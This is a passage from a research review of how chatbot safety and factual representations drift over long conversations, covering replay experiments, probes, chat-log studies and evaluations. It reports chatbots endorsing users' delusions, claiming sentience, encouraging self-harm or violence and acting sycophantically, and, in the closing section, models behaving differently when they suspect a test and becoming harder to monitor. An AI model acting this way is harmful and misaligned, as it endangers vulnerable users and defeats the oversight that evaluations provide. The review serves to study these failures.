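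If something similar happens between a person and a model, the slow buildup happens in the exchange, not inside the model. The model replies a little more warmly than the user wrote, the user responds in kind, and the cycle repeats. In a transcript, this would look just like gradual decay. A user who changes the subject would break the cycle, which fits what happened when the user in the broker conversation asked for practical explanations.

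*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from the MATS research programme, shows that the timing of drift can vary. In its tests, two copies of a model talked to each other for 30 turns. Some partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, were repeating the same stock phrases within 2 to 11 turns. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, so one test forbade them in the system prompt. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the two copies were building a branching system for making decisions.

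That delay could come from dilution of the system prompt or from feedback between the two models, which would take time to overcome the instruction even if the instruction kept its full effect. In all three runs that combined the same prompt with a specific topic, climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing, although it became very technical. These are informal observations of a few conversations, and they concern odd behaviour more than unsafe behaviour.

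The post also reports that when one copy of Grok played a human user, the conversation still went from spreadsheets to strings of capital letters and emojis about video games and fantasy football. The users in the Assistant Axis experiments were models too, so some of the measured drift could have started with the simulated user. Lu and colleagues found drift with all three models that played the users, so a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to be the cause, but the three could share habits that people don't have. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

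## Replaying conversations to find when internal representations change

Researchers can avoid simulating users by giving a model a finished transcript, including the assistant's replies, and measuring its activations at each point. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method, called replay, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* to track how a model represents facts. Some false answers scored as false at the start of a conversation but as true after a few turns.

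To test turn 6, researchers give the model the first six turns, add a question and record the activations. They restart from the same six turns for each new question, so no question affects another.

However, replay only shows how a history affects a model once that history is in the context. It doesn't show how often the model would have produced that history itself, so it can't provide a hazard or a survival curve.

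### Fitting a factuality direction

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The team found a direction for factuality in three steps.

1. They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "no" were then right equally often, so a direction that only told the two words apart would be useless.
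2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations as it processed that word.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the answer was factual. They used 90% of the questions for fitting and kept the rest for testing.

The regression gives every answer a score, φ, which is higher the more factual the answer looks along the direction. The *margin* adds up the differences between the right and wrong answers over all the questions q:

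margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, other answer)]

Here is an invented example with two questions:

| Question | Factual answer, start | Other answer, start | Difference | Factual answer, later | Other answer, later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a blocked chakra cause a fever? (No) | 2 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Is a chakra invisible on an X-ray? (Yes) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
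| Margin | | | 7 | | | −5 |

A negative margin means the wrong answers score as more factual than the right ones overall. If a conversation lowered every score by 4, the margin would stay at 7, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A margin near zero is ambiguous, since the right and wrong answers may score about the same in both pairs, or the right answer may score higher in one pair and lower in the other.

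### Opposite day

The first test was a three-turn conversation. At turn 1, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The next two turns each contain a question and a false answer, such as that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The margin for held-out science questions dropped sharply after turn 1 and then became negative. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

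Gemma's view of the Earth's size probably didn't change in three turns. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction had tracked the answer the model should give, which is normally the true one. Similarly, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had found that when models were told to answer dishonestly, a classifier could still use their activations to predict the "True" or "False" that the instructions called for.

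Lampinen and colleagues wanted a direction that opposite day would not reverse, so they refitted the regression with opposite-day versions of the questions included. The new direction had to identify the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They used it for the remaining factuality measurements, but it accounts for only one way the factual answer can differ from the expected one.

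### Topic claims flip while general facts hold

The team then replayed two longer conversations. One was part of a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

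| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation. When the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close as possible to the original, the margin changed in much the same way. The text was therefore enough to cause the change, regardless of who wrote it. This fits any explanation in which the model responds to its context, including evidence accumulation and persona drift. It counts against explanations that require the model to have chosen its earlier replies.

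The selective change is evidence against the idea that a long context weakens everything the model has learned, because general facts should then have been affected too. Weakening also can't explain the reversal, because it would move the margin towards zero and accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma got every chakra question wrong, so something in the text must have pushed it towards the false answers.

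Gemma may also have been harder to shift on the general facts, since it began with 99% of them right but only 78% of the chakra questions. A fairer comparison would use general questions with the same starting margin as the chakra questions. The team also chose the layer partly by how well it separated general facts during the replayed conversations, which favours a layer where that separation lasts. However, the pattern was similar across the later layers, and Gemma's answers to general questions stayed 95% correct.

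### Arguments, corrections and stories

To test for changes in both directions, Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The length of the context can't explain these swings, because if accumulated text weakened the model's grasp of facts, the margin could only fall as the conversation grew.

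The swings also don't fit a single running total of precedents, in which each new message should matter less as the total grows. The evidence account could still explain them if the model keeps a separate record for each character. Earlier messages would then establish what the two characters believe, and the current turn would determine which one the model plays.

One more exchange could also undo part of a long shift. The team added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user calls the conversation an evaluation and asks for a review, and the scripted assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive, so the earlier text still had some influence. The margin for general facts fell, which the team had not expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

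Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. In two further scripts, a user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about its claims. One about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that playing a role matters more than reading about it.

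That conclusion is plausible, but the stories also differed from the conversations in their claims and number of turns. A stricter test would use the same sentences once as the assistant's own statements and once as a character's lines in a story.

A study of role-play seems to suggest the opposite. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and measured whether outdated beliefs moved towards the true side of a truth direction. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, the outdated beliefs moved by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B, even after it was trained on in-character answers. Prompting models to role-play, or giving them examples in the context, also changed what they said much more than how they represented it.

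Sturgeon and colleagues measured activations at the end of a standalone statement, while Lampinen and colleagues measured them at a "Yes" or "No" that answered a question. What fits the conversation may affect activations more at an answer than at a standalone statement. The roles also differed, since Gemma's scripts contained claims about the assistant itself rather than about a Victorian naturalist. Running both measurements on the same model and transcript would show which difference matters.

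### Steering can work backwards

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether steering has the same effect before and after a conversation. They fitted a second direction, using activations just before the answer, that predicts whether "Yes" or "No" is correct. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes, and the effect was similar after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to say no.

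The team compared only an empty context with a complete conversation, so the results don't show at which turn the effect reversed. They also used activations from a different position in the text, so the test doesn't show that the factuality direction controls Gemma's answers. But the reversal shows that a fixed intervention tested on short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation. That risk could extend to methods such as activation capping along the Assistant Axis, although capping made replies safer in several longer conversations.

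### When the direction itself changes meaning

A direction fitted on short prompts may no longer measure the same thing at turn 15. If so, a falling curve may reflect a change in how the model encodes factuality rather than in which statements it represents as factual.

Suppose a model separates true from false answers equally well throughout a conversation, but the direction that separates them slowly rotates. After a rotation of θ, the gap between true and false answers, measured along the original direction, is cos θ times its original size. It falls to half at 60°, reaches zero at 90° and is negative at 120°. To a researcher who measured only the original direction, the model would seem to gradually lose its ability to tell true from false answers and then reverse them, even though that ability had not changed.

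In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that short-prompt measurements fail in conversations. Their probes are classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They applied probes trained on single questions to 423 conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece. In three of the four models, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction representing missing information in conversations was 57° to 81° away from the space of single-question directions.

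Because of this, in 74% to 98% of conversations, the old probe also indicated about one or two turns too early that the user had given enough information. Nobody in these conversations was trying to change the model's beliefs or character, so a reading can reverse without either of those causes.

Other work points to the same problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context irrelevant to a statement's truth still noticeably shifted the statement's representation along truth directions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements misclassified almost all of the negated versions in some early layers, though the problem disappeared in middle layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's representation of harmfulness shifts during an attack and often stops matching the one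 found with single prompts. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) criticises sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, for assuming that concepts behave the same way throughout a text.

Lampinen and colleagues raise this problem, and their results partly address it. The same direction still separated correct from incorrect answers about general facts at the same point in the conversation, so it had not stopped working altogether. Gemma's answers about the topic also became wrong, so the change was not confined to the probe. But the wrong answers are also consistent with a direction that tracks whichever answer suits the conversation. The direction's stability on general facts also depends on the method used to find it. Directions found with a technique that does not use correct answers often did worse than chance on general facts after a long conversation.

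### Checks on a moving direction

One remedy is to refit the direction at each turn, though the refitted probe may be picking up topic or wording. When Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on conversations, the score rose to about 0.93, but at any one turn, a classifier given only the words in the user's messages did about as well. Researchers should therefore compare a refitted probe with a text-only classifier.

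Refitting the regression on the topic questions alone can't show what the reversal means. If the scores for true and false chakra answers had swapped places, a new regression would reverse its sign and separate them perfectly, whether Gemma now treated the false claims as true or had only changed how it encoded them.

A better test fits a single direction to general and topic questions from the same turn, labeled with their real answers, and then checks it on new questions of both kinds. If one direction works for both, the model still separates true from false on the topic the same way it does on other subjects. If none does, the model's representations of the topic claims have probably shifted relative to those of ordinary facts.

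Some evidence suggests that probes can find a shared direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did little better than guessing when a model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all of these cases together worked well on each. But in a separate test with a smaller model, steering along a shared direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. So researchers may be able to read the truth from a direction that the model does not use to choose its reply.

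Several other checks would help to date a change:

- *Measure the angle.* Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the directions separating true from false completions with and without added context. The angle was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned. Plotting such an angle at each turn would show whether a falling margin coincides with a rotation.
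- *Recalibrate at every turn.* Sturgeon and colleagues place scores on a scale set by known true and false statements. Repeating this at each turn would correct for a conversation that shifts or stretches all the scores.
- *Test the belief in behaviour.* They also have the model assert a claim, then challenge it or ask a question whose answer depends on it. Llama trained to play historical characters stood by the characters' outdated beliefs only 14% of the time.
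- *Steer at every turn.* If the same push starts to have the opposite effect at turn 8, the direction's role in the model has probably changed by then.

In the pharmacy example, a researcher could replay the transcript and ask at every turn whether doubling the dose is safe. If the margin turned negative at turn 14 and passed these checks, the shift would have come six turns before the recorded failure, which happened at turn 20 only because the customer didn't ask again until then. If the margin was still positive at turn 20, the assistant might still have represented the dose as unsafe but agreed with the customer anyway. That conclusion holds only if the probe works on sycophantic answers, and ordinary truth probes often don't.

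### From factual claims to safety failures

The replay experiments cover only a few scripts, most of them extreme. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, so the team could not test it on the longer scripts. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the right answers about consciousness are disputable.

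Factuality is also only indirect evidence about safety, because Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether a negative margin comes before a harmful reply. They also took their measurements after an answer had been filled in, so the question and answer may themselves have changed the role the model was playing.

Replay has a further weakness with newer models, which may react to replies they did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted false earlier answers about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, still accepted the inserted answer as its own. Models almost never mentioned such edits when they were only asked to continue a conversation. A replay could therefore understate the effect a history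 would have on a model that had written it.

Anthropic has used replay to test safety directly. It had Claude models continue real conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm that users had held with other, older Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The response therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the earlier conversation.

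In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Recovery in one kind of conversation therefore doesn't reliably predict recovery in another. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports less sycophancy from two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, when they continued conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic argues that replay makes it harder to change course because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Replacing those replies with better ones while keeping the user's messages the same would test that explanation.

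## Records of real conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI responded to real cases with a post in which it wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and weaken in long conversations. It gave no failure rates and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the post followed news of a lawsuit filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with ChatGPT before his suicide in April 2025. One case isn't enough to tell whether the length of those conversations contributed to his death.

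ChatGPT also uses separate programs called classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. OpenAI said that these classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. A harmful reply that reaches a user may therefore have got past both the model's training and a classifier, and its timing doesn't show which of them let it through.

### What developers have reported since

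OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The risk to a user depends on whether that figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contain no failure, one in twenty goes wrong. If 95% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, only about 8% of 50-reply conversations contain no failure.

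In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. These figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The updates address a kind of failure that can only happen late in a conversation. A user might mention suicidal thoughts and, much later, ask a question about medicines that would be harmless from anyone else. If the model simply answers, it may have failed to connect the question with the earlier message, rather than become less careful. OpenAI also has a model write short safety summaries that can carry such warning signs into later conversations, so a user's earlier messages can affect even the first turn of a new ChatGPT chat.

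Anthropic's replay results, described earlier, compare Claude models on real conversations but don't give the risk at each turn.

### The logs of nineteen users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

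These logs include conversations far longer than any simulated test. The longest has 5,067 messages (about 2,500 turns), a hundred times the length of the longest *SPINE* conversations. But the median conversation has only 14 messages (about seven turns).

The team developed 28 codes for what a message does, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing suicidal thoughts. Gemini 3 Flash applied them, reading each message with the three before it. To check the labels, human raters coded 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans agreed with one another at 0.61, and Gemini agreed with their majority at 0.57. Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It applied a code 299 times in this sample, and the human majority agreed in 183 of those cases.

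The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in its text, but more than 70% in a figure caption. Both numbers depend on a broad definition. The most common sign was positive affirmation, which can be ordinary courtesy. Another was telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance, which Gemini found in 37.5% of chatbot messages. That label was unreliable, since Gemini applied it to 13 of 20 messages in the check and the human majority agreed on only four.

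The clearest safety failures followed messages about suicide and violence, which two researchers checked by hand. After 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. After 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in 33% of cases according to one passage and 17% according to another. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the failures came early or late in a conversation.

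### Romance, sentience and conversation length

Moore and colleagues report that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims of sentience are much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns. Their evidence is a regression that uses the current message's content and position in the conversation to predict how many messages remain. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

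The regression compares messages at the same relative position in different conversations, for example halfway through a short one and halfway through a long one, rather than early and late messages within one conversation.

Suppose that one conversation in ten is romantic from the start and lasts 200 messages, a steady 30% of which are romantic. The other nine last 20 messages each, and 3% of those messages are romantic. Nothing changes within any conversation, yet this regression would estimate that the conversation continues about three times as long after a romantic message as after any other message.

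Moore and colleagues mention that romantic messages may also prolong conversations. A user who is told that the chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking, so the safety failure could be making the conversation longer.

Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs can't be used to estimate what share of long conversations go wrong, because they leave out people who talked to a chatbot for 2,000 turns without trouble.

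### How long the influence of a message lasts

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the order of messages in the same users' logs. They estimated how likely each message was to endorse a delusion, meaning a belief that is impossible or highly implausible. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this effect fades at a constant rate. They estimated four effects, because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's.

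The table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of a delusional chatbot reply. The numbers follow from the published averages if each effect has faded by one step when the next reply comes.

| Position of the reply | After a delusional user message | After a delusional chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Second | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 1.4 |
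| Tenth | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The user affects the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's own earlier replies influence it for longer. Averaged over all chatbot messages, the chatbot influenced itself more than four times as much as the user did. This fits evidence accumulation, except that an earlier reply's influence halves after about two and a half replies.

Such short-lived effects can still add up. With no earlier delusional messages, the chance of a delusional reply is about 7%. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the chance would climb to about 80%, even without any influence from the user. But about 90% of that increase would happen within eight or nine replies. These estimates suggest that a failure can start at any point and then sustain itself, but not that the risk keeps rising over hundreds of turns.

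However, the model has no term for position in the conversation, so it couldn't have detected a slow rise of that kind. It may also overestimate the self-influence, because consecutive replies about the same subject will resemble each other even if neither affects the other. The program that labelled each message also read the three before it, so one delusional reply could have affected the label of the next.

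The chatbot seems to have influenced the users too. The model fitted the logs significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed that effect. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which user and chatbot encourage each other. But something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could also affect the user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's replies.

In one simulation, the build-up was slower. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a model imitate Reddit users, based on five posts from each, and talk to three other models for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased progressively when the imitated user had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hallucinations, but stayed level or declined for other users. The increase may partly reflect how a model plays a troubled person, since it was told to stay consistent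 with that person's posts.

### Giving the same histories to other models

A log of GPT-4o's replies can't show how much of its behaviour came from the conversation and how much from the model itself. To separate the two, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave the same conversations to 16 models, including GPT-4o again. It used 677 histories (589 without duplicates) of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users. Each model answered each user message after reading the original conversation up to that point, and its answers never became part of the history.

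Every model read the same text, so differences between their replies must come from the models or from chance. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in histories chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
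| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 11% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

The first row exaggerates how much newer models have improved, because the team chose histories in which the original chatbot often showed the behaviour. GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again, so its second run is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-5.4 did far better and Grok 4.20 did worse on the first three measures. A long delusional conversation therefore doesn't force the next reply to be delusional.

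Part of the gap between GPT-4o's two rows may come from ChatGPT's system prompt or memory, which the test did not reproduce. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people use.

Like replay inside models, this method can't provide failure turns, because GPT-5.4 might have steered many of these conversations elsewhere much earlier.

### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

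Moore and colleagues also tested the effect of history length, on GPT-5.4 only, by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the short history. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

If that rise were caused by conversation length and spread evenly over the 350 messages (about 175 turns), it would be about 1.3 percentage points in a 20-turn test. Most of the simulated tests described earlier would have missed a change that small.

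But the 30.0% rate covers all the histories, while the 41.1% rate covers only those with at least 350 earlier messages. If half of the histories came from long conversations and failed 41% of the time at any length, and the rest failed 19% of the time, the overall rate would be 30% without extra messages and 41% with them, even though length had no effect. For two other measures, delusional replies and discouragement of violence, the team also compared the same histories at every length, which avoids this problem.

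A further analysis tried to separate the effect of length from that of precedent by holding constant the share of earlier replies that showed the behaviour being measured. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4, so precedent doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

Context dilution could explain the rest, but so could the content of the added messages. They came from the same troubled conversation and included the user's claims, which the analysis did not hold constant. A control with 350 messages of harmless talk, like the chat about Kyoto and Bauhaus in the GHOST experiment, would show whether length matters by itself.

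### Sycophancy from the first message on

If a chatbot is equally sycophantic at every turn, sycophancy alone can't explain why it fails at turn 200 and not at turn 2. Either it had many chances to fail and eventually did, or something else changed during the conversation.

Often the user changes during a conversation while the chatbot keeps behaving the same way. A chatbot that praises every idea does little harm to someone planning a novel about time travel. If the same person says 300 messages later that they have built a time machine, praising the idea supports a delusion. Benchmarks in which a user repeats an objection leave out this escalation because the user's position stays the same.

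The logs suggest that sycophancy alone is often not enough to make a chatbot endorse a delusion. Even by the lower estimate, 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but about 29% endorsed delusions, so at least 40% were sycophantic without endorsing one. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when it had extra conversation history, but its sycophancy did not clearly change. Both findings depend on a broad definition of sycophancy, under which a model that congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety received the maximum score for positive affirmation.

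### Models that suspect a test

Logs of real conversations have an advantage over simulations, in which the model may suspect that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous model. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for the previous model, so a model's replies often don't reveal that it suspects a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them.

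A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and increasing that awareness had the opposite effect.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the timing of failures as well as their number. Suppose the model's real risk of failure is 5% at every turn and suspicion halves it. If a simulated user's requests become steadily more contrived, the chance that the model suspects a test might grow from 20% at turn 1 to 100% at turn 10. The measured risk would then fall from 4.5% to 2.5%, although the risk in real use was constant. If a long, natural conversation instead made the model less suspicious, the measured risk would rise.

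These findings come from other kinds of tests, so it is unclear how large this effect is in simulated conversations about mental health. *DelusionEval* may also have this problem. To protect users, it replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and could suggest that the chat is a test.

During limited internal use of an autonomous agent, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and wrote new tests based on it. Chat developers could similarly use real conversations to study when failures occur, by drawing a random sample that includes uneventful ones and labelling every reply. They could then estimate the hazard in actual use, meaning the chance of a failure at each turn given none before it, although users who leave early could still bias the estimate.
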